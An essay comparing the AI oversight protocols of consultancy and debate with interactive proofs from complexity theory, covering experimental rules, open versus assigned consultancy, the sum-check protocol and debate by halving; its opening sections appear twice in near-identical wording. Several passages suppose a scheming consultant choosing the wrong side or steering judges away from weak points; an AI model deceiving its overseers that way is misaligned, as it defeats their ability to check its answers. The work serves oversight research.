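# One prover or several: interactive proofs as a model of consultancy and debate

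## What are consultancy, debate and interactive proofs, and why compare them?

Consultancy and debate are two ways for a person or a weak AI model to use a stronger model to answer a question too hard for the weaker party alone. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer, and a judge, who may ask the AI questions, decides whether to accept that answer. In debate, two AIs argue against each other, and a judge decides between them. Both are part of scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do.

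Interactive proofs come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Like consultancy and debate, an interactive proof pairs a powerful party that nobody trusts with a weak party that must reach a verdict. Since the 1980s, theorists have studied versions with one powerful party and with several, and have proved how hard a question the weak party can settle in each. No such theorems exist for real models and real people. Whether the ones from complexity theory can be applied to them depends on how well the definitions match.

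### How the protocols run

Debate is the older of the two protocols. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents receive the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to compare two destinations and follow the one line of objection the debaters chose, rather than survey every destination in the world.

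Experimenters have mostly changed one rule by assigning the debaters opposite answers, one right and one wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did this with human debaters and questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then the judge and debaters took turns. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of certified quotation from the story. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer at every turn, and chose when to stop.

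Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the baseline for these debates. The judge still sees two answers, but only one expert speaks, defending an answer assigned at random. Judge and consultant alternate until the judge ends the session. The consultant gets twice the length of a single debater, so that a round contains as much argument and quotation under either protocol. In both, the judge's score is log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who assigns 80% to the correct answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.42. The logarithm rewards judges for reporting what they believe, and the penalty discourages them from having the experts read out the whole story.

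Studies with language models have usually fixed the length of the exchange in advance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), both debaters write simultaneously for three rounds, seeing only the arguments from earlier rounds, and the judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. Debaters have 150 words per argument and consultants have 300. The judge questions the consultant between speeches in consultancy but stays silent in ordinary debate. A variant called interactive debate lets the judge comment after each round. Consultancy is run twice on each test question, once for each answer, and the reported accuracy is the average of the two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same format, with three simultaneous turns per debater,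 at most 100 words a turn, and questions from the judge only in consultancy.

In many of these comparisons, only the consultancy judge may ask questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, left questions out of debate because Khan and colleagues had found that they brought no improvement. That is a reasonable simplification in an experiment, but it matters when applying the theory, because the verifier in a one-prover interactive proof relies almost entirely on its questions to test the prover's claim.

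A second advocate adds both a case for the other answer and a reply to the first advocate's case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) separates the two with a protocol called double consultancy, in which the judge reads speeches for both answers side by side but neither speaker responds to the other. Anything debate adds to double consultancy must therefore come from refutation.

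### Assigned and open consultancy

In the consultancy described so far, the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound right. Assigning the consultant a wrong answer brings out the dishonest advocacy that such training might produce by accident. It also makes consultancy comparable to debate, since a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right half the time.

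In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024) proposed it as a better baseline in *Open consultancy*. During training, the consultant picks a side and earns reward for convincing a non-expert of it. After training, the side it picks is the final answer. Suppose the best case for the correct answer has convincingness *c*₁, the best case for the incorrect answer has convincingness *c*₂, and the consultant knows both. A consultant that wants reward will pick the correct answer whenever *c*₁ > *c*₂, even if it would rather deceive. Assigned consultancy needs *c*₁ > *c*₂ just to do better than chance, so on this argument the open version is often better and at worst slightly worse.

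A commenter under the post disputed the premise, arguing that a non-expert who hears only one speaker may find a plausible argument that √3 is rational as acceptable as one that it is irrational, and can tell which fails only by comparing the two. If so, there is no reason to expect *c*₁ > *c*₂ in consultancy, and where *c*₁ < *c*₂, a scheming expert who can choose a side will always choose the wrong one. The objection seems right to me, but it is a stronger argument against relying on any consultancy for such questions than against using open consultancy as a baseline.

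## What are consultancy, debate and interactive proofs, and why compare them?

Consultancy and debate are two ways for a person or a weak AI model to use a stronger model to answer a question too hard for the weaker party alone. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer, and a judge, who may question it, decides whether to accept that answer. In debate, two AIs argue against each other, and a judge decides between them. Both belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do.

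Interactive proofs come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. An interactive proof also pairs a powerful but untrusted party with a weak party who must reach a verdict. Since the 1980s, theorists have studied versions with one powerful party and with several, and have proved how hard a question the weak party can settle in each. Whether those theorems apply to real models and judges depends on how well the definitions match.

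### How the protocols run

Debate is the older of the two protocols. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents receive the same question and each states an answer, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to compare these two destinations and follow the one line of objection the debaters chose, rather than survey every destination in the world.

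Experimenters have mostly changed one rule by assigning the debaters opposite answers, one right and one wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did this with human debaters and questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, then the judge and debaters took turns. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotation from the story. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer at every turn, and chose when to stop.

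The same researchers introduced consultancy as the baseline for these debates. The judge still sees two answers, but only one expert speaks, defending an answer assigned at random. The judge and consultant take turns until the judge ends the session. Each of the consultant's turns can be twice as long as a single debater's, so that a round contains as much argument and quotation under either protocol. Both protocols score the judge by log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who ends at 80% on the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.42. The logarithmic term rewards judges for stating what they believe, and the penalty discourages them from having the experts read out the whole story.

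Studies with language models have usually fixed the length of the exchange in advance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), both debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, seeing only the arguments from earlier rounds, and the judge then read the transcript and picked an answer. A debater had 150 words per argument and a consultant 300. The judge stayed silent in ordinary debate, could comment after each round in a variant called interactive debate, and questioned the consultant between speeches in consultancy. Each question got two consultancies, one for each answer, and the reported accuracy is the average of the two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar format, with three simultaneous turns per debater, at most 100 words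 a turn, and questions from the judge only in consultancy.

In several of these comparisons, only the consultancy judge may ask questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, left questions out of debate because Khan and colleagues had found no improvement from them. That is a reasonable simplification for an experiment, but it matters when relating the results to theory, because the verifier in a one-prover interactive proof relies almost entirely on its questions to check the prover's claim.

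A second advocate gives the judge both a case for the other answer and a reply to the first advocate's case. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separate the two with a protocol they call double consultancy, in which the judge reads speeches for both answers side by side but neither speaker responds to the other. They attribute any benefit of debate over double consultancy to refutation.

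### Assigned and open consultancy

In assigned consultancy, the kind described so far, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer about half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound right. Assigning wrong answers deliberately elicits the dishonest advocacy that such training might produce by accident. It also makes consultancy comparable to debate, since a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right only half the time.

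In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed it as a better baseline. During training, the consultant picks a side and is rewarded for convincing a non-expert of it. After training, the side it picks is taken as the final answer. Suppose the best case for the correct answer has convincingness *c*₁, the best case for the incorrect one has convincingness *c*₂, and the consultant knows both. A consultant trained to be as convincing as possible will pick the correct answer whenever *c*₁ > *c*₂, even if it would rather deceive. Assigned consultancy does better than chance only if the same inequality holds.

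A commenter under the post disputed the premise, arguing that a non-expert who hears only one speaker may accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational as readily as one that it is irrational, and that only comparing the two exposes the bad one. If so, there is no reason to expect *c*₁ > *c*₂ in consultancy, and when *c*₁ < *c*₂, a scheming expert free to choose its side can always choose the wrong one. The objection is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument against relying on any kind of consultancy for such questions than against using open consultancy as a baseline.

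The experiments of Kenton and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. They obtained open consultancies by keeping only the sessions in which the consultant model had been assigned the same answer it gave when asked directly. The model's own answer was correct for 88% of questions that came with a source text, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always believed the consultant would score those percentages in open consultancy and 50% in assigned consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude that forcing consultants to argue for false answers can make consultancy artificially weak, and they compare debate with the open version. Assigned consultancy is still the right test of how well judges do against an expert who is trying to deceive them.

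### Interactive proofs

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined a conversation between two machines. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier has little time, but it can toss coins, keep the results secret, and ask questions that depend on them. At the end the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The pair forms an interactive proof for a class of claims if it meets two conditions:

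- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with high probability, say at least 2/3.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover whatever gets the verifier to accept except with small probability, say at most 1/3.

The fractions are conventional. The verifier can repeat the whole conversation and accept or reject by majority, and its chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions.

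Their first example shows how a weak party can catch a much stronger one in a lie. Squaring each number from 1 to 6 and keeping the remainder after division by 7 gives only 1, 2 and 4. The number 3 is therefore not a square in this arithmetic, and the prover wants to convince the verifier of that. The verifier secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends the prover a random square, and on tails it sends a random square times 3, which always comes out as 3, 5 or 6. The prover must name the coin toss, which it can do because the two groups do not overlap. If the prover instead claims that 2 is not a square, it can only guess the toss, because a square times 2 is again 1, 2 or 4. Its chance of guessing twenty tosses correctly is about one in a million. With 7 the verifier could have checked the claim itself, but when Goldwasser and colleagues wrote, nobody had a fast method for large numbers whose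 factors are unknown. The verifier's part in the protocol is just as easy for those numbers.

The verifier does not need to trust the prover or know how it works. It needs to trust only its own coins.

### How complexity theory measures a question

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or cube. For a question of length 60, a method whose steps grow as the square of the length takes about 3,600 steps, while a typical exponential method takes about 2⁶⁰, which is over a billion billion. Theorists treat polynomial time as roughly the limit of what is practical, and the verifier in an interactive proof must run in polynomial time.

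A complexity class is the set of problems that can be solved, or whose answers can be checked, within a stated limit. P contains the problems that can be solved in polynomial time, such as matching candidates to jobs so that everyone gets a post they qualify for. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time method can check. Scheduling conference sessions, an application that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* mentions, is in NP because a proposed timetable is easy to check for clashes, even though finding one without clashes may be hard.

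PSPACE allows a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. An example is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the rules limit the number of turns. There are exponentially many ways to play, but a machine can try them one after another and reuse the same memory for each. EXP allows exponential time. An example is whether White can force a win from a given chess position on a board of any size. NEXP contains problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. An example is whether a square floor can be covered with tiles from a given set of patterns so that the patterns match at every edge. If the floor's width in tiles is given as a thirty-digit number, the problem is short to state, but a layout that proves the answer is "yes" has up to 10⁶⁰ tiles.

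Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that EXP is larger than P and that NEXP is larger than NP, but it is unknown whether NP is larger than P.

An oracle answers a question in one step without showing how it found the answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses oracles to represent human judgment or a database such as the web, neither of which is a program that a verifier could inspect.

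### What the comparison is for

Irving, Christiano and Amodei applied this theory to AI safety. They asked how hard a question a limited judge can supervise if the models have unlimited ability and only the judge's feedback holds them back. A person who can answer a question can train a model by example, which they likened to P. A person who can only recognize a good answer can reward the model for producing one, which they likened to NP. But an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and a criticism that points out the flaw may itself need criticism. To study how much such exchanges can help, they replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and found that debate with perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE. They offered this result as an analogy and left it to experiments to test whether people can do the algorithm's job. Their single-agent case didn't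 let the judge use randomness or ask questions, so it understates what one prover can do.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a general correspondence between training methods in machine learning and interactive proofs. For the two protocols here it looks like this:

| Interactive proof | Oversight protocol | Where the match is loose |
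|---|---|---|
| Prover | Advocate (consultant or debater) | The classical prover has unlimited computing power; a model does not |
| Verifier | Judge | A verifier carries out every check correctly; a judge makes mistakes |
| Claim | Answer under dispute | A claim has a mathematical definition; an answer may depend on human judgment |
| Soundness | Resistance to persuasion | Soundness covers every false claim and every prover; an experiment samples a few of each |

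Soundness concerns only false claims, so its nearest counterpart in an experiment is the judge's accuracy when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer to defend. Accuracy averaged over right and wrong assignments mixes soundness with completeness.

According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a consultancy is sound only if the judge accepts solely on the basis of checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Letting the judge ask questions is not enough. The paper gives the example of an organizer who reviews a conference schedule by testing one requirement at random. If there are 50 requirements and one hidden clash, a single test has a 2% chance of finding it, and the organizer has to test 48 of the 50 to be 95% sure of finding it. Interactive proofs provide checks that save the judge a great deal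 of work, whereas plain spot checks like these save almost none.

### Two different guarantees

A one-prover proof protects the verifier from even a malicious and arbitrarily clever prover, without needing another party. Debate guarantees a correct verdict only if at least one debater is honest. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) formalizes debate with three parties: a prover who argues for the claim, an opponent who argues against it, and a verifier. If the claim is true, an honest prover must win against every opponent. If it is false, an honest opponent must defeat every cheating prover. The definition gives no guarantee when the claim is false and both the prover and the opponent are dishonest.

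Here, being honest includes being competent. Chen and colleagues point out that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, with the right incentives to oppose each other. Irving and colleagues hoped that the rules of debate would supply the incentive, since an agent wins by exposing the other's lies. They based their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but said that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

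A debate with one honest side gives a reliable verdict whichever way it goes. In a one-prover proof, a rejection does not establish that the claim is false, because the prover can always fail on purpose. But the judge in a debate depends on the honest side to speak up. If Bob has never heard of expedited passports, the traveller goes to Alaska, and the judge has no way of knowing that anything was missing.

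## How much can a single prover prove to a weak verifier?

### A written case

In the simplest case, the prover sends one message, and the verifier checks it without asking questions or tossing coins. The claims a prover can establish this way are exactly those in NP. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) gives the example of colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. To show that such a colouring exists, the prover sends one, and the verifier checks that the points at the two ends of each link differ in colour. If no such colouring exists, any message the prover sends will fail the check.

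A consultant who submits a written case and takes no questions works under the same rules, which is why Irving and colleagues matched a single agent to NP. Such a consultant can easily show that a flaw exists. Suppose a contract's terms depend on sixty yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the goods arrived late and whether the buyer had insurance. If the terms contradict each other under some combination of these, the consultant can give the judge that combination, and the judge can confirm the contradiction by checking the contract against it.

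If the contract has no contradiction, the consultant has a much harder job. The obvious proof goes through all 2⁶⁰ combinations. The claim that there is no contradiction belongs to co-NP, the class of claims that nothing of some easily checked kind exists. Some claims in co-NP have short proofs. For example, to claim that a number is prime is to claim that no smaller number except 1 divides it, and every prime has a short proof of this. But nobody knows how to write short proofs for all of co-NP, and most theorists believe it is impossible.

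The same asymmetry appears in the story experiments of Michael and colleagues. A consultant can use a certified quotation to prove that the story contains a particular sentence. But to prove that nothing in the story contradicts an answer, the consultant would have to quote the whole story, which the length limits don't allow.

### Coins without questions, and questions without coins

If the verifier may toss coins after reading the message, the class becomes MA, for Merlin and Arthur. László Babai named the prover after the all-powerful magician and the verifier after the king. Lund and colleagues call these messages "publishable proofs", because a reader can use coin tosses to check one years after it was written, without the prover's help.

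Flipping coins can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose a consultant multiplies two square tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with a thousand rows and columns, and claims that the product is *C*. Redoing the multiplication by the schoolbook method takes about a billion steps. Freivalds' check, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example of a test with a known chance of exposing a false claim, takes about three million. The judge writes down a random column of a thousand zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by it, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the answer with *C* times the same column. If any entry of *C* is wrong, the two answers differ at least half the time. Twenty repetitions take sixty million steps and leave at most about a one in a million chance of missing the error. Most theorists nevertheless expect MA to equal NP, which would mean that coins alone reduce the judge's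 work but don't let the judge check any harder class of claims.

Questions alone don't help either. Arora and Barak (2007) prove in *Computational Complexity* that a verifier who asks questions but tosses no coins can verify only claims in NP. Each of its questions depends only on the claim and the prover's earlier answers, so the prover can work out the whole conversation beforehand and send it as a single message. The verifier then checks that it would have asked these questions and that the conversation ends in acceptance. If the claim is false, no such conversation exists, because otherwise a cheating prover could give the same answers and convince the verifier.

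Coins also don't help a verifier who will not risk accepting a false claim. For that verifier, one accepting conversation, together with the coin tosses behind it, proves the claim, so the prover could have written it all down at the start. To get beyond NP, the verifier has to tolerate a small chance of accepting a false claim.

If the consultant can foresee all the judge's questions, an interview doesn't let the consultant prove anything more than a written memo would, though it may be easier to follow.

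### Random questions

In the test for squares devised by Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier uses both coin tosses and questions, and the prover has to name the result of a secret toss. If the verifier alternated heads and tails instead of tossing a coin, a prover could answer correctly every time without being able to tell the two groups of numbers apart.

For several years theorists thought that this combination added little to NP. They had interactive proofs for a few problems not known to be in NP, but Lund and colleagues recall that they generally believed the hardest co-NP problems had none. This view changed within a month. According to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of university notes, Noam Nisan showed on 27 November 1989 that several provers can prove the answers to counting problems. On 13 December, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that one prover is enough.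 On 26 December, Adi Shamir extended their method to everything in PSPACE. The result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of claims that one prover can establish when the verifier may both toss coins and ask questions.

### The sum-check protocol

Counting matters because a prover who can prove how many of something exist can also prove that none exist. The contract is free of contradictions if the number of bad combinations is 0, so the prover can show that it has no contradictions by proving that count.

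Lund and colleagues worked with a different count, the number of ways to pair off *N* boys and *N* girls when only some pairs are allowed. Finding one complete pairing is easy, but counting them all is as hard as counting any set of things that are individually easy to check. Other researchers soon found the version that Arora and Barak present, which directly counts the combinations that satisfy a logical formula.

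The prover and verifier first turn the formula into a polynomial, a step called arithmetization. They write 1 for true and 0 for false, then replace "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, "not *x*" with 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" with 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). If the formula states that the contract contradicts itself, the resulting polynomial *g* equals 1 at every bad combination and 0 at every other, so adding up *g* over all combinations counts the bad ones. But *g* also has a value at inputs such as 10 or 57, which correspond to no circumstances, and the verifier will ask about those.

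All the arithmetic takes place in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. The prime has to be larger than the largest possible count, because otherwise a false count could leave the same remainder as the true one.

Suppose *g* has *n* variables, each with an exponent of at most *d*, and the prover claims that *g* sums to *K* over all inputs of zeros and ones. The protocol runs as follows.

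1. The prover sends a polynomial *s*₁(*X*) in a single variable. An honest prover obtains it by putting *X* in place of *x*₁ and adding up *g* over all 0/1 values of the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that *s*₁ has no exponent above *d* and that *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = *K*. If either check fails, it rejects.
3. The verifier picks a random number *r*₁ from the field and sends it to the prover. The prover now has to defend a new claim: when *x*₁ is fixed at *r*₁, the sum of *g* over the remaining variables is *s*₁(*r*₁).
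4. They repeat these steps for *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, fixing one more variable each time.
5. Once every variable has a value, the verifier computes *g*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) itself and accepts only if the result equals *s*ₙ(*r*ₙ).

An honest prover always passes. The verifier evaluates *g* once, instead of 2ⁿ times.

### A worked example

Let *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁, and let *p* = 101. At the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), *g* equals 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 3.

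An honest prover claims 3 and sends *s*₁(*X*) = *g*(*X*,0) + *g*(*X*,1) = *X* + 2*X* = 3*X*. The verifier checks that *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = 0 + 3 = 3. Suppose the verifier then picks *r*₁ = 10. Since *s*₁(10) = 30, the prover now has to show that *g*(10,0) + *g*(10,1) = 30. It sends *s*₂(*X*) = *g*(10,*X*) = 10*X* + 10, and the verifier checks that 10 + 20 = 30. If the verifier next picks *r*₂ = 7, then *s*₂(7) = 80. The verifier computes *g*(10,7) = 70 + 10 = 80 on its own and accepts.

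Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. If it sends the true polynomial 3*X*, the verifier finds that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 and rejects. So the prover has to send a false polynomial whose values add up to 4, such as 4*X*. Because *x*₁ has no exponent above 1 in *g*, the true and false polynomials are both straight lines, and two different lines meet in at most one point, here *X* = 0. If the verifier picks *r*₁ = 0, which has a 1/101 chance of happening, the prover's new claim is true and it can answer honestly from then on.

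With *r*₁ = 10, the prover must now defend the false claim that *g*(10,0) + *g*(10,1) = 40, when the true value is 30. To do so, it has to send another false polynomial, such as 20*X* + 10, which passes the next check because 10 + 30 = 40. This polynomial agrees with the true one, 10*X* + 10, only at *X* = 0. If the verifier picks *r*₂ = 7, the prover's polynomial gives 150, which leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 101. The verifier calculates *g*(10,7) itself, gets 80, and rejects.

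The prover has two chances to get lucky, each with probability at most 1/101, so it escapes with probability at most 2/101, or just under 2%. (The exact figure for this prover is 201/10,201, because it needs the second chance only when the first has failed.)

In general, two different polynomials whose exponents do not exceed *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. A cheating prover therefore goes undetected in a given round with probability at most *d*/*p*, and in the whole protocol with probability at most *nd*/*p*. If the sixty-variable contract gives a polynomial with exponents up to 200, and *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound is about five in a quadrillion. The verifier reads sixty polynomials with at most 201 coefficients each, around 12,000 numbers in all. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces the protocol from its origins in complexity theory to the cryptographic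 proofs now used to check computations.

### Why the lie comes out

The prover must commit to each polynomial before learning where the verifier will test it. If it knew in advance that *r*₁ would be 10, it could claim that the sum is 4 and send 88*X* + 59. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1, 59 and 147, add up to 206, or 4 in the field. Its value at 10 is 939, or 30 in the field, which matches the true polynomial. The prover could then answer honestly in every later round, and the verifier would always accept the false sum.

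The verifier's coins need not stay secret, however. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier announces each random number right after picking it. Goldwasser and Sipser proved that a verifier who reveals every coin can do as much as one who hides them, with at most two more rounds. The prover must still give each answer before it learns the coins used to check that answer.

The protocol also depends on the encoding, which turns a lie about one input into an error at almost every input. A prover who behaves as if *g*(1,1) were 3 instead of 2 is in effect using the polynomial 2*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁, which produces the false lines 4*X* and 20*X* + 10. This polynomial differs from *g* at only one of the four 0/1 inputs, but over the whole field it differs wherever neither *x*₁ nor *x*₂ is 0, which is at 10,000 of the 10,201 possible inputs.

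The benefit of encoding the problem as polynomials grows with its size. With sixty variables, a verifier who tested one ordinary combination at random would have one chance in 2⁶⁰ of finding a single altered value. But polynomials that differ at that combination also differ at nearly every point of a large enough field, so a test at one random point will very likely reveal the difference. Spot checks on a conference schedule have no such encoding, so if one of fifty requirements has a clash, checking one at random has only a one in fifty chance of finding it.

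### From counting to PSPACE

Shamir's extension deals with claims that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as the claim that the first player can force a win at turn-limited Go. This means there is an opening move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to the end of the game. Arithmetization replaces "there is" with a sum over the values 0 and 1, and "for every" with a product over the same values. The claim is true if the final number is not zero.

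Each product can double the exponents, so after forty of them the prover might have to send a polynomial with a trillion coefficients. Shamir rewrote the formula with extra variables to keep the exponents small. Alexander Shen later found a simpler way, adding rounds that lower the exponents. This works because 0 and 1 equal all their own powers, so replacing *x*⁵ by *x* doesn't change the polynomial's value when *x* is 0 or 1. With either method, one prover can convince a weak verifier that the first player wins, even though nobody plays the other side.

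One prover can't go beyond PSPACE. Given any verifier, a machine with polynomial memory can work out how likely the best possible prover is to convince it. The machine goes through every possible conversation, reusing the same memory for each, averaging over the verifier's coins and choosing the best answer at each of the prover's turns. This may take exponential time, but it determines whether the claim is true.

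Irving and colleagues found the same class, PSPACE, for debate, so the gap in their paper between one agent and two disappears once the judge can ask random questions.

To prove with this method that a formula has no satisfying combination, though, the prover has to compute sums over exponentially many combinations, which theorists believe is harder than finding out whether a satisfying one exists. A consultant could therefore know that a contract is sound and still be unable to prove it this way. Lund and colleagues asked whether a prover who can answer only questions about existence could prove that a formula has no satisfying combination, and Arora and Barak still listed the problem as open in 2007.

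The prover doesn't have to be trying to persuade anyone. Lund and colleagues point out that their verifier can question an ordinary computer program that is supposed to count pairings, because the verifier only asks about other pairing problems of the same kind. The verifier either becomes confident that the program's original answer is right or learns that the program makes a mistake somewhere. This checks one answer at a time without certifying the whole program, which is what a judge needs when relying on a particular answer from a model whose general reliability is unknown.

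### Which of these is consultancy?

A single prover can prove a great deal to a weak verifier under ideal interrogation. The formal counterpart of consultancy therefore depends on what the judge is allowed to ask and able to compute.

| What the judge may do | What one prover can establish | Form of consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Read one message | NP | A written case |
| Read one message and toss coins | MA, probably equal to NP | A written case with random spot checks |
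| Ask questions without coins | NP | An interview the consultant can foresee |
| Ask a fixed number of random questions | AM, probably far smaller than PSPACE | A short random interrogation |
| Ask random questions for as long as polynomial time allows | PSPACE | A full random interrogation |

The fourth row shows that randomness isn't enough if the interrogation has too few rounds. If the number of rounds stays the same however long the claim is, a single random question and one answer can replace them all. If such short proofs existed for all of co-NP, the infinite series of classes that theorists believe lies between NP and PSPACE would collapse to its first few. The original protocol of Lund and colleagues takes about *N*² rounds for *N* boys and *N* girls, and Babai's shortcut reduces this to about *N*. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, so they don't set an exact limit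 on an experiment with questions of one size. But they give a reason to expect that a consultancy of two or three rounds will prove much less than one prover could with more rounds.

The judge must also be able to do the last step, which was computing *g*(10,7) in the example. A person can say what a contract requires if the goods arrive late, but not what it requires if lateness equals 10. So the method fails when the judge is a black box. Chen and colleagues have designed other single-prover protocols with AI oversight in mind.

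Human judges also seldom choose their questions at random. They follow up on what the consultant has just said, which lets a deceptive consultant steer them away from the weak point. Zhang and colleagues allow follow-up questions, but only if every round also includes a check that the consultant's answers can't weaken. The consultancies of Khan and colleagues have no such check, so in formal terms they are closer to a written case than to the interrogation behind IP = PSPACE. When those judges believe a false answer, we learn little about how much a single prover could prove to a judge who asked better questions.

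## What does a second prover add?

A second prover can help a verifier in two ways. The provers can compete, so that each has a reason to expose the other's lies, or the verifier can keep them apart, so that neither knows what the other was asked. In ordinary debate, the provers compete but hear everything the other says. The classical proof systems with several provers keep them apart, but the provers are on the same side and may all be lying. Competition and separation let the verifier settle different classes of problems.

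### Competition

Irving and colleagues illustrate what an opponent contributes with a debate about counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she says there are 4 primes from 1 to 8, which is true, and 3 from 9 to 16, where there are only 2. Because the two figures must add up to 7, at least one must be wrong, and Bob picks the wrong one. Alice then splits the 3 into 1 for 9 to 12 and 2 for 13 to 16, and Bob picks 13 to 16. After four splits Alice is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 15 is prime, and the judge checks it. If her original count had been right, she could have given true figures throughout, and Bob would have had no false figure to pick. For the numbers up to 2⁶⁰, the debate takes sixty splits, and the judge still checks only some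 additions and one number.

The same halving works for every problem in PSPACE. Suppose *m* bits describe the complete state of a machine, including its memory. The machine has at most 2ᵐ different states, so if it hasn't answered after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Alice claims that after 2ᵐ steps the machine has answered "yes" and stopped. She writes down its state at the halfway point. Bob chooses which half of the run to dispute, Alice writes down the state in the middle of that half, and so on. After *m* rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's claim is false, at least one half is false in every round, and Bob chooses a false half. If her claim is true, she writes down the real states, so both halves are always true.

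Theorists usually describe this as a game played on a formula. Alice claims that

∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ … φ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …),

which means that there is a value of *x*₁ such that, for every value of *y*₁, there is a value of *x*₂, and so on, that makes φ true. Alice picks the *x*s, Bob picks the *y*s, and the judge puts the values into φ and works out the result. If the claim is true, Alice always has a good choice whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob does. In the halving argument, the *x*s are the states Alice writes down and the *y*s are Bob's choices of which half to dispute.

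For example, suppose a contract governs sixty yes-or-no decisions that a buyer and a seller make in turn, and the question is whether the buyer can avoid a penalty whatever the seller does. Alice makes the buyer's decisions and Bob makes the seller's. The judge reads only the sequence they produce, out of 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, and checks whether the contract imposes a penalty.

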